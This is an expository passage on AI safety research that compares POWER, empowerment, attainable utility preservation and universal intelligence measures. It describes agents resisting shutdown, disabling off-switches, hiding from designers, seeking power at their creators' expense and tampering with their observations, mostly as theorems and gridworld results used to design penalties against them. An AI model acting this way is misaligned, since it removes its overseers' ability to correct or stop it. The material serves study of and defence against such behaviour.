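Turner and colleagues also define the *optimality probability* of an action, the probability that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution. This measures how often an agent that already knows its goal would choose the action, while POWER measures how much reward an agent could get from a state on average.

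Actions that are equally likely to be optimal can lead to very different POWER. In the hall, each of the four locations has the highest reward with probability ¼, so the left door and the stairs are equally likely to be optimal. But the left door leads to a POWER of 0.781, and the stairs lead to 0.5. Staying in the hall would preserve the most POWER, but it is also optimal for only a quarter of reward functions, because a robot that knows its reward is highest in the office gains nothing from keeping easy access to the laboratory.

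Optimal policies do stay out of the basement for three quarters of reward functions, because there are three other places to be. Turner and colleagues get a similar result for a grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which one square is a place to avoid. If rewards are independent and have the same continuous distribution on every square, sufficiently patient optimal agents avoid that square, which could represent being shut down, for 10/11 of reward functions. Their more general theorems, which compare reward functions by permuting rewards among states, identify environments where most optimal policies seek POWER.

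They also show that optimal policies don't always seek POWER. In one of their examples, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, one action leads to a state with POWER ¾ and another to a state with POWER ⅔, but the first action is optimal with probability ⅓ and the second with probability ⅔.

A simple floor plan gives the same four numbers. A robot stands at a fork between a north passage and an east passage. The east passage leads to rooms B and C. The north passage leads to room A and connects to the east passage. The rooms have independent uniform rewards, and the passages have zero reward. A very patient robot can get the best of three rooms from the north passage but only the best of two from the east passage. It still goes north only when A is the best room, because the north passage is a detour on the way to B or C.

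### Empowerment: control without reward functions

A well-known alternative to POWER makes no use of goals. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, defines empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from information theory, where it measures how much information a noisy line can carry. In this case the agent is the sender, its actions are the message, and the world is the line. For a horizon of $n$ steps,

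$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n).$$

The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits that the state after $n$ steps reveals about the actions that led to it. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including random ones. Like POWER, empowerment measures potential. *Empowerment* stresses that an agent only works out how it could affect the world and need not act in the way that achieves the maximum.

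In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. If the robot's sensors tell it exactly where it is, its empowerment over one step is 2 bits in the hall, because it can reach four locations. It has 1 bit in the laboratory and none in the basement. Empowerment ranks these locations in the same order as POWER, but on a different scale. With uniform rewards, doubling the number of places to settle from 100 to 200 raises POWER only from 0.990 to 0.995, since the best of 100 rewards is already close to the maximum. Empowerment rises by one bit, as it does when the number goes from two to four.

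Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the discount factor. Over two steps, the laboratory's empowerment rises to 2 bits, the same as the hall's. Lengthening the horizon doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a robot must go from the hall into one of two rooms, then back to the hall, and so on forever. Its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit for odd horizons and 0 for even ones, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. POWER does converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1, to 7/12 for uniform rewards.

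They also object that empowerment can miss how a choice now limits choices later. Consider two buildings, each with two anterooms and two inner rooms, where the robot enters an anteroom and then an inner room, where it stays. In the first building, both anterooms lead to both inner rooms. In the second, each anteroom leads to a different inner room. The robot has two possible locations at every step in either building, so empowerment from the entrance is 1 bit at every horizon. But in the second building, the robot may have to accept a poor anteroom to get a good inner room. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, POWER at the entrance is 0.667 in the first building and 0.651 in the second.

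This last objection depends on the version of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that measures information about the whole path rather than the final state, and lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Over two steps, the first building allows four paths and the second only two, so their empowerment is 2 bits and 1 bit, respectively. This version still requires a fixed horizon. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), claims only that POWER "seems better" than empowerment.

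*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which analyses how people can lose control to an AI adviser, criticises POWER for requiring a distribution over reward functions and for mixing control with luck. Empowerment avoids both problems. But empowerment has no connection to reward, so losing it doesn't show how much less a person can achieve by their own standards, and the paper uses it only as a sanity check.

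The criticism about luck is correct, but how much it matters depends on the reward distribution. Excluding the starting state's reward removes only one step of luck. If a dead end always gives a reward of 1, an agent there has a POWER of 1 and an empowerment of 0 bits. With independent uniform rewards, every dead end has a POWER of exactly ½, so this cannot happen.

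## Attainable utility: counting changes in what an agent could achieve

POWER averages over all goals at each position, so the robot's laboratory and office have equal POWER even though each is better for some goals and worse for others. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) keeps the goals separate. It trains an agent on one task and penalises it for increasing or decreasing its ability to pursue other goals. As in the work on POWER, "environment" means the dynamics alone.

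AUP is older than POWER and was designed to prevent side effects. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot whose designers give it an incomplete reward function. If the robot goes to the wrong place, they can correct the reward function and try again, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore stay able to serve the correct goal, even though nobody has written that goal down. Turner et al. proposed that it preserve its ability to serve a set of other goals, in the hope that this would also preserve its ability to serve the correct one.

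### The penalty

The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which the agent never has to pursue. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the discounted reward the agent could obtain under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and followed the best policy for $R_i$ from then on. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

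The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for its actual task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator is the total value the agent could attain after doing nothing, so doubling every auxiliary reward makes no difference.

In this example, the robot is in the hall, $\gamma = 0.9$, and each of three auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 in a single room. Staying in the hall counts as doing nothing.

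| Auxiliary goal | Stay | Left door | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Office | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Basement | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2.52 | 17.1 |
| Penalty divided by total value after staying | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The left door costs little because the robot can come back. The stairs cost about seven times as much.

### Why the penalty is not a change in POWER

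Suppose an action raises the attainable value of one of two equally likely goals from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of the other from 0.6 to 0.4. The average stays at 0.5, so average optimal value, on which POWER is based, does not change. But each goal's value moves by 0.2, so the mean absolute change is 0.2. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner also describes taking the absolute value of each change before averaging.

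The change in the average is never larger in size than the mean absolute change, and the two are equal in size only if no goal gains while another loses. For the robot, the left door lowers the average of the three values by 0.24, while the mean absolute change is 0.84. For the stairs, the figures are 5.1 and 5.7, which are much closer because most of the change is in one direction. An agent penalised only for changes in POWER could ruin its ability to achieve one goal without penalty, as long as it improved its ability to achieve another by the same amount, whereas AUP would penalise both changes.

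Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, even though designers would be glad if it became better at the correct goal. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, hiding from them preserves its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. That is a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

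At each step, AUP compares acting with doing nothing from the current state. If it compared the present with the starting state instead, the agent would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to avoid a penalty, because the vase would have broken in that world.

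Looking only one step ahead can still miss a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing in the first step, it could still disable the switch in the second, so the attainable value is nearly the same either way. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is 1, although a value of 250 depends on whether the switch is disabled. Versions of AUP that plan with a model of the world avoid this problem by simulating several steps of waiting before they compare values.

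### The 2018 proposal and its weights

Turner introduced AUP in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. This version sums over every computable utility function $u$ that scores a history of actions and observations between 0 and 1, rather than over a chosen list of auxiliary goals. It weights each $u$ by $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the length of a program for $u$. Legg and Hutter's weights have the same form, but they apply to dynamics and rewards together, while Turner's apply only to goals and the agent's own model supplies the dynamics. Legg and Hutter also add up what a given policy achieves, whereas Turner adds up changes in the best the agent could do.

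The post also proves that an agent cannot change its ability to serve its own goal without changing its ability to serve at least one other. The penalty therefore can't be zero for every useful action. Turner needed a unit for setting how much penalty was acceptable, and he used the penalty for making one paperclip. He accepted that no real application could include all computable utility functions, and his first experiments used simple goals such as reaching a particular arrangement of the board.

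### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grid levels with a few dozen states each. In Options, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner, and a slightly longer route avoids this. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path. In Correction, the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Offset is the level with the vase on the conveyor belt. In Interference, the agent can stop a pallet from reaching a person.

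The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task. The experimenters deducted 2 from its score for the side effect, but did not include this deduction in its reward. By default there were 30 auxiliary reward functions, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes to learn their values, then trained for 2,000 more. The experimenters compared AUP with versions that changed one design choice, and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for losing access to states.

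| Agent | Difference from AUP | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | None | None |
| Decrease AUP | Penalises only losses | Correction |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Offset |
| Starting state AUP | Compares with the start | Correction, Interference |
| Model-free AUP | Has no model and compares one step ahead | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Penalises lost access to states, compared with never having acted | Correction, Offset |
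| Standard | Has no penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

These results are stronger evidence for the design choices than for the use of random goals, because Turner and his co-authors expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it counted gains and compared step by step. The planning agents also had perfect models of their tiny worlds.

The strength of the penalty also mattered. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, which made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The agent still gained 0.33 by finishing at the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, but it never finished with any $\lambda$ above 1.

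### How few random goals were enough

Five random reward functions were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that attainable values are correlated across goals, because otherwise they should have had to draw an enormous number of reward functions before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

The robot's building shows how such a correlation can arise between unrelated goals. Its four locations again have independent random rewards between 0 and 1. If the robot goes down the stairs instead of waiting in the hall, its attainable value falls for more than 70% of these reward functions. If five are drawn at random, the chance that attainable value falls for none of them is less than one in 500. The values fall together because the staircase cuts the robot off from three of the four locations. The left door has no such effect, since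 every loss there is small and some goals gain. A few random goals can therefore detect a large, irreversible loss of options, but they are little help in judging ordinary movements. The unlucky case remains possible, because a correct goal that favoured the basement would benefit from the stairs.

Random rewards over whole states suit the crate level particularly well. Pushing the crate into the corner rules out every state in which it is somewhere else, and if each state gets its own random reward, some of the best states are likely to be among those ruled out.

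Turner says on AXRP that he had no formal explanation when he wrote the gridworld paper. He began working on POWER to find out what in the structure of the world links an agent's abilities to achieve different goals.

### SafeLife

An environment with only a handful of states is a weak test of AUP, and Wainwright and Eckersley, in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), thought AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells, and it can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming near it.

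In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red cells. Its reward did not depend on green cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent. For each task, they generated four sets of eight levels and usually trained five agents on each set.

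A reward function that assigned random numbers to billions of states would have been impossible to learn from, so the experiment used a single auxiliary reward function of another kind. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for a million steps to learn the values of this reward and, on most tasks, for 3.9 million steps to learn the task with the penalty. The experiment compared this agent with one trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty.

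| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting grid, led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where the grid was static apart from the agent's actions. But agents trained with it earned less reward, and usually none when yellow cells kept appearing. AUP penalized pushing crates only slightly, because the agent could put them back.

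Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of many different goals, so that almost any single goal would reveal the damage. Their other results make this less certain. When they replaced the trained network with a random formula applied to a blurred image of the grid, side effects fell by 48% on the task with random yellow cells but only slightly on the others. The successful auxiliary reward was built without information about the task, but it did reflect regularities in what the agent had seen, so it was not entirely random. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one made the results worse, although more had helped in the gridworlds. If the goals were merely correlated, the extra ones would be redundant rather than harmful. Turner and colleagues could not explain this, and they also wondered whether the penalty was helping the agent learn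 the task in some other way. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

### Do random goals track what people care about?

The main objection, which AXRP host Daniel Filan puts to Turner, is that people care about the temperature and pressure of the air in a room, not the position of each of its vast number of molecules. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* similarly argues that most random utility functions would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that cannot perceive molecules would avoid the problem, but might also miss a poisonous gas. The contributor suspects that no measure can be both useful and completely neutral about values.

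Turner replies that the auxiliary goals should have the same format as the agent's task. A useful task reward already refers to objects and features instead of molecules, and random goals in those terms should generally work well. This is a reasonable answer for a robot among vases, but part of the objection still stands, because someone has to choose the terms, and that choice carries information about what people value.

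*Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that for advanced agents the content of the goals hardly matters, because power is useful for almost all of them. More energy and computing power would help an agent arrange molecules as well as make paperclips, so a large gain in resources would change how well it could achieve almost any goal. Breaking a vase, however, barely changes what an agent can do with air molecules. The argument therefore covers seizures of power much better than ordinary side effects. Turner told Filan that power would be the greater worry with a very capable agent, but that he had come to doubt there was a clean way to prevent power-seeking through utility maximisation.

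Filan also asks why the penalty is based on the agent's abilities when a broken vase is a loss to its owner. Turner answers that the agent's actions are much easier to specify than a person's. If people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do what they want, then its abilities limit how much they can lose. He admits that the agent's abilities and people's abilities do not always match, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) draws the same distinction. It notes that AUP protects the agent's own options, and it puts a constraint on harm to the people affected ahead of the agent's objective.

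*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) modifies the penalty itself, replacing attainable values with arbitrary scoring functions. It adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Designers would then not have to guess $\lambda$, but Turner's own doubts about AUP concern what happens once they can set it. He expects competing firms to allow their agents a little more impact each time, until one allows too much.

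## Measures that vary goals and environments separately

POWER and attainable utility vary the goal inside one environment, while Legg and Hutter vary the goal and the dynamics together. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed a third arrangement, with separate probability distributions for goals and environments. He wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are general to some degree but also specialised. Goertzel and Monroe (2017) point out in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that people are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in seventeen dimensions. A measure can allow for this by giving more weight to the environments and goals that an agent is likely to encounter.

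"Environment" in this section means the dynamics alone, except where it refers to Legg and Hutter's measure.

### Pragmatic general intelligence

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) restates the definition. The distribution $\nu(\mu)$ gives the probability of each environment $\mu$, and the distribution $\gamma(g,\mu)$ gives the weight of a goal $g$ in that environment. The weight has to depend on the environment because some goals make sense only in some environments. For example, winning at chess requires a chessboard.

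A goal is a function that turns a stretch of history into rewards. It also has natural time-scales, since nobody can judge a chess player after two moves. Goertzel writes $\tau_{g,\mu}(n) = 1$ if it makes sense to judge performance over $n$ steps and 0 if it does not. The value term is the expected reward that policy $\pi$ collects during an interval $T$ while it has the goal $g$:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \in T} r_t\right].$$

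The *pragmatic general intelligence* of the policy is the weighted sum of these values, where $|T|$ is the length of the interval:

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}.$$

Goertzel's agent receives the current goal as an extra input, alongside its observations and rewards. The Two Coins Game shows how that input can increase an agent's winnings. Suppose the coins are fair with probability 0.8 and otherwise loaded, so that each lands heads 80% of the time. The player's goal is either to guess the number of heads correctly or to guess it incorrectly, and success in a single round pays $1. One policy is to guess 1 whatever the goal. Another is to guess 1 when the goal is a correct guess and 0 when the goal is an incorrect one.

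| Coins | Goal | $\nu$ | $\gamma$ | Weight | "Always guess 1" | "Read the goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Be right | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fair | Be wrong | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Loaded | Be right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Loaded | Be wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

"Always guess 1" scores 0.50, and no policy that ignores the goal can do better. "Read the goal" scores 0.578, the most a player can get without knowing which coins are in use. A player who knew both the goal and the coins could reach 0.61. Goertzel's agent is given the goal but has to learn the dynamics, and it has no time to do so in a single round.

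The example uses one interval because the general formula weights environments and goals by probability but has no distribution over intervals. If ten steps is a natural length for a goal, every ten-step interval counts in full, and an endless interaction contains infinitely many of them. Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the sum converges.

### Concentrating a distribution on a single case

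If the only goal is to be right, both policies score 0.464, because the extra input always has the same content. The score is then still an average over environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, but each set of dynamics comes with only one goal.

To reproduce Legg and Hutter's weights, one has to keep both distributions. This is always possible where the reward depends only on the visible history, because any weighting of pairs splits into a weight for the dynamics and a conditional weight for the goal. For weights based on Kolmogorov complexity the split is, up to a constant factor,

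$$2^{-K(\mu,g)} \approx 2^{-K(\mu)} \cdot 2^{-K(g\mid\mu)},$$

where $K(g\mid\mu)$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the goal once a shortest description of the dynamics is available. So the separation alone does not change which tasks count or by how much. It lets the designer of the test set the two kinds of weight independently, and it lets the agent see the goal. Goertzel and Monroe describe the 2010 definition as treating the complexity of goals and environments "in a more balanced way", though they concede that the result still depends on who defines complexity.

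Suppose instead that the coins are always fair. "Always guess 1" scores 0.50 and "Read the goal" scores 0.5625. The second score is also the average optimal value of the player's position, without discounting, because that policy makes the best guess for each goal. This is as close as Goertzel's measure comes to POWER. The two still differ because Goertzel's measure gives a lower score to a player in the same position who always guesses 1.

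If both distributions are concentrated on a single task, a specialist can get the top score. For example, a chess computer would be maximally intelligent by this measure if $\nu$ and $\gamma$ contained only chess.

### Computing resources and breadth

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not consider how much computation an agent uses. *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, a 2011 paper, points out that two agents that behave identically therefore get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation. Legg and Hutter defend this choice by arguing that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses.

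Goertzel's second measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides by those resources. Let $\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)$ be the probability that the agent consumes $Q$ units while it pursues the goal, with time, memory and energy merged into one number. Then

$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\frac{\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}.$$

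Dividing penalizes computation severely. If "Read the goal" takes one unit, it still scores 0.578. If "Always guess 1" takes a tenth of a unit, which is plausible for a program that reads nothing, it scores 5. An agent that uses little enough computation can outscore almost any competent one. The formula also multiplies the average of $1/Q$ by the average reward, so the score doesn't reflect whether the attempts that used more computation were the successful ones. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids the division by treating low resource use as a separate objective and weighing it against success at the goals.

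He also defines an agent's *intellectual breadth*. He multiplies the agent's efficiency in each combination of environment, goal and interval by that combination's weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Breadth is the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. An agent that succeeds in only one combination has an entropy of zero. The rescaling removes the overall level of success, so an agent that earns 1% of the available reward in every combination is as broad as one that earns all of it using the same resources. Goertzel describes breadth as largely independent of the degree of ability, and it is informative only alongside a measure of that ability.

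### Scoring an agent whose goal is unknown

Goertzel's measure works for an agent that takes on whatever goal the tester supplies. It is harder to score an agent that already has its own goal, unknown to the tester. The LessWrong forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* proposes scoring such an agent by restating Legg and Hutter's measure in terms of utility functions and "using an average of utility functions weighted by their K-complexity" (Kolmogorov complexity).

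Taken literally, the average does not do what the post wants. The agent keeps its own goal throughout, so its policy is the same for every utility function $u$ in the average. If $h$ is the history it produces and $w(u)$ are the weights, scaled to add up to 1, then

$$\sum_u w(u)\,\mathbb{E}[u(h)] = \mathbb{E}[\bar u(h)], \qquad \bar u(h) = \sum_u w(u)\,u(h).$$

Averaging over goals combines them into a single goal, $\bar u$, and the agent's score depends only on how well it happens to serve $\bar u$. The score includes the agent's success at goals it never had, and success at its own goal counts only in proportion to that goal's tiny weight in the average.

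The compromise may also fail to distinguish between agents. Every utility function $u$ with values between 0 and 1 has an opposite, $1-u$, whose program is only slightly longer or shorter. If opposites had exactly equal weights, $\bar u$ would be ½ for every history and all agents would tie. In the coin game, if being right and being wrong are equally likely goals, a player who doesn't know the goal succeeds half the time with any guess. Similarly, Alexander and Hutter prove that, for universal intelligence with punishments, every agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0 when the reference machine has the right symmetries. On a less symmetric machine, agents with unknown goals would get different scores only because the machine gives some goals shorter programs than their opposites.

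One reply to the LessWrong post objects that the average "yields worst-case complexity". This probably alludes to a theorem by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi about running times. When simpler inputs get more weight, an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst, because "the input on which this algorithm is slowest" is a short description. Similarly, for any agent with a short program, "anything except what this agent does" is a goal with a fairly short program, so the agent's worst goal always has a noticeable weight. But its best goal, "exactly what this agent does", also has a noticeable weight, so the objection seems weaker for goals than for running times.

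Another reply rejects the restatement altogether, arguing that preferences concern the state of the world, which an agent generally cannot observe in full. This is a sound objection to utility functions over observations. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a later post on the same subject, calls this the ontology problem and warns that an agent with such a goal would be inclined to tamper with what it observes. The objection does not rule out utility functions over world states that an agent can only estimate.

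A tester could instead try to infer the agent's goal. *Measuring Optimization Power* recommends inferring a mind's preferences from part of the evidence, using them to infer its power, and then using both to predict what will happen. This is worthwhile only if the predictions improve enough to justify the added complexity of assuming a mind. For example, if a coin always lands heads, assuming that it wants to land heads adds complexity but predicts no more than "it always lands heads" does.

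Without some such penalty for complexity, the tester could always find a goal on which the agent scores well. A stone, for example, scores perfectly if the goal is to lie still. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls this the degeneracy problem: for some utility functions, very simple agents are optimal although they do nothing that anyone would call intelligent. The post asks whether one could judge an agent's intelligence without first specifying a utility function, and admits that its proposed metric does not solve the problem. Penalizing goals that take longer to describe helps with contrived ones, since "exactly what this agent does" takes about as long to describe as the agent. It helps less with the stone, whose goal is simple, so the tester also has to ask whether the goal was at all hard to achieve.

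### AIXI with a utility function

Wyeth and Hutter work out the mathematics of a universal agent without rewards, a version of AIXI that maximises the expected utility of the whole history in the usual mixture of environments. They argue that the original AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received, which is a reason to study agents whose goals people can specify.

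They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as closely as desired. Their counterexample for discontinuous functions is an agent that receives utility $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$, and 0 if it never does. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better and no policy is best. The function is not continuous because, however long the agent has waited, its final utility could still be 0 or close to 1.

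Some programs in the mixture stop producing output after a while, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so the mixture's probabilities can add up to less than one. One interpretation of the missing probability is that the agent may die, in which case the utility function must also cover histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They then calculate expected utility with the *Choquet integral*, which assumes the worst continuation.

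These interpretations can lead to opposite decisions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 2 at each step, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Each choice of 2 carries a 50% risk that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. If ending means death without further reward, always choosing 2 is worth only ⅔. Under the ignorance interpretation, always choosing 2 is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, the lowest possible in this environment. The conflict disappears if 0 is a possible reward and none are negative, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just as death does, and the Choquet integral reproduces AIXI's ordinary value.

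The ignorance interpretation also has an advantage in computability. If an algorithm can approximate both a non-negative utility function and the probabilities of histories from below, it can approximate the Choquet value from below too. An algorithm generally cannot do this for the ordinary value under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative.

Wyeth and Hutter average over environments but not over utility functions, and they don't compare agents, so their work doesn't provide an intelligence score. One could score any policy by its expected utility in their mixture, but the score would measure performance on only one chosen goal.

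### How the goal reaches the agent

Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, observed that nobody knows the utility function or the environment in advance, except in special cases. A reward signal lets an agent learn about both and keeps scores comparable. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Legg and Hutter's measure covers only agents whose utilities are rewards from the environment, because it would otherwise favour agents with high utility values. An agent that assigned a utility of 1 to everything would get a perfect score under its own utility function.

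Goertzel avoids this inflation because the tester's goal determines the reward. His agent must be able to use a goal it receives as input. This resembles the problem that led Legg and Hutter to reject spoken instructions, but it is milder because the agent also receives the rewards that the goal generates. Over a long interval, an agent that could not understand the goal could still learn it by trial and error, losing only the reward it missed while learning. An agent that understood the goal but preferred its own would still score badly.

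In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the designer builds the goal into the agent, so a new utility function makes a new agent. A test of generality over goals would therefore have to score the rule that turns a utility function into a policy. Goertzel's agent can be described the same way, since a policy that takes the goal as an input contains one ordinary policy for each goal.

McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, tries to avoid imposing a goal from outside by deriving the reward from the environment itself, given a choice of which resource to count, such as program length, running time or energy. Different resources give different rewards, and some make the measure easier to compute than others. An algorithm can compute it in polynomial time when the resource is the number of actions, but the version based on program length is uncomputable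 without an oracle. McCane scores an agent's competence relative to the best possible performance and, separately, how quickly that competence improves with experience. The tester must still choose the resource, and an agent with other aims would still appear incompetent.

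## Are the two averages mirror images?

Universal intelligence and POWER are not mirror images. Turner and colleagues fix the world and vary the goal. Legg and Hutter vary the world, but they do not keep the goal fixed, as a mirror image would require. The two schemes also average different quantities.

In this section, "environment" means the dynamics together with the rule that assigns rewards, as it does for Legg and Hutter. "Dynamics" means what Turner and colleagues call the environment.

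### Universal intelligence already averages over goals

Legg and Hutter tell every agent to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments. The Two Coins Game and its reversed version, which rewards wrong guesses, use the same coins but have opposite goals, and the sum over environments includes both.

Sorting the sum by dynamics shows how much the goals vary. Where rewards depend only on the visible history, an environment consists of dynamics $T$ and a reward rule $R$, so

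$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{T} \left[\, \sum_{R} 2^{-K(T,R)}\, V(\pi, T, R) \right].$$

The inner sum keeps the dynamics fixed and runs over every computable reward rule that respects the limit on total reward. This is already an average over goals in a single world. The outer sum repeats it for all other computable dynamics. Legg and Hutter therefore vary goals, as Turner and colleagues do, and vary the dynamics as well. (The sets of goals still differ, since one is a weighted list and the other a continuum.)

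This is easy to miss because the notation uses a single symbol for both the dynamics and the rule for rewards. Hutter describes the shared symbol as a matter of convenience in a footnote to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*.

Only the instruction to maximise the reward signal stays fixed, and it is part of how Legg and Hutter score an agent. Alexander and Hutter show what changing it would mean by defining an agent's dual, which acts after any history as the original would if every reward in it had the opposite sign. The dual of an agent that seeks reward in effect avoids it. Legg and Hutter would treat this dual as a different agent with its own low score, not as the same agent with a new goal.

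### Achieved value and optimal value

The schemes also differ in that universal intelligence averages the value an agent achieves, while POWER averages optimal value. An average can therefore vary whole environments or only reward functions, and it can use achieved or optimal value. Two of the four possible combinations are neither universal intelligence nor POWER.

One of these varies whole environments and averages the optimal value of each. Hutter uses this quantity as an upper limit. Suppose the possible environments $\nu$ have weights $w_\nu$ that add up to 1. He proves that

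$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, V(\pi,\nu) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \max_{\pi} V(\pi,\nu).$$

The left side is the best average that any single policy can achieve, which is AIXI's score under Legg and Hutter's weights. The right side uses the best policy for each environment separately. The inequality holds because the policy that is best on the left obtains at most the optimal value in each environment, so its average can't exceed the average of the optimal values. In the example of the robot's two buildings, the left side is 7.4, from the "search" policy, and the right side is 9, from the best policy in each row.

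The remaining combination keeps the dynamics fixed, varies the reward function and averages what a given agent achieves. Researchers in *zero-shot reinforcement learning* test their agents this way. As *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) defines the problem, the agent first studies records of how a world behaves, without any rewards. A tester then specifies a reward function, either as a formula or through a small sample of states and their rewards. The agent must produce a good policy immediately, with no further planning or learning. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, writes the average score as

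$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[ V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0) \right],$$

where $\beta$ is a distribution of reward functions, $s_0$ is the starting state and $\Phi(r)$ is the agent's summary of the reward function $r$. The policy depends on the goal only through this summary.

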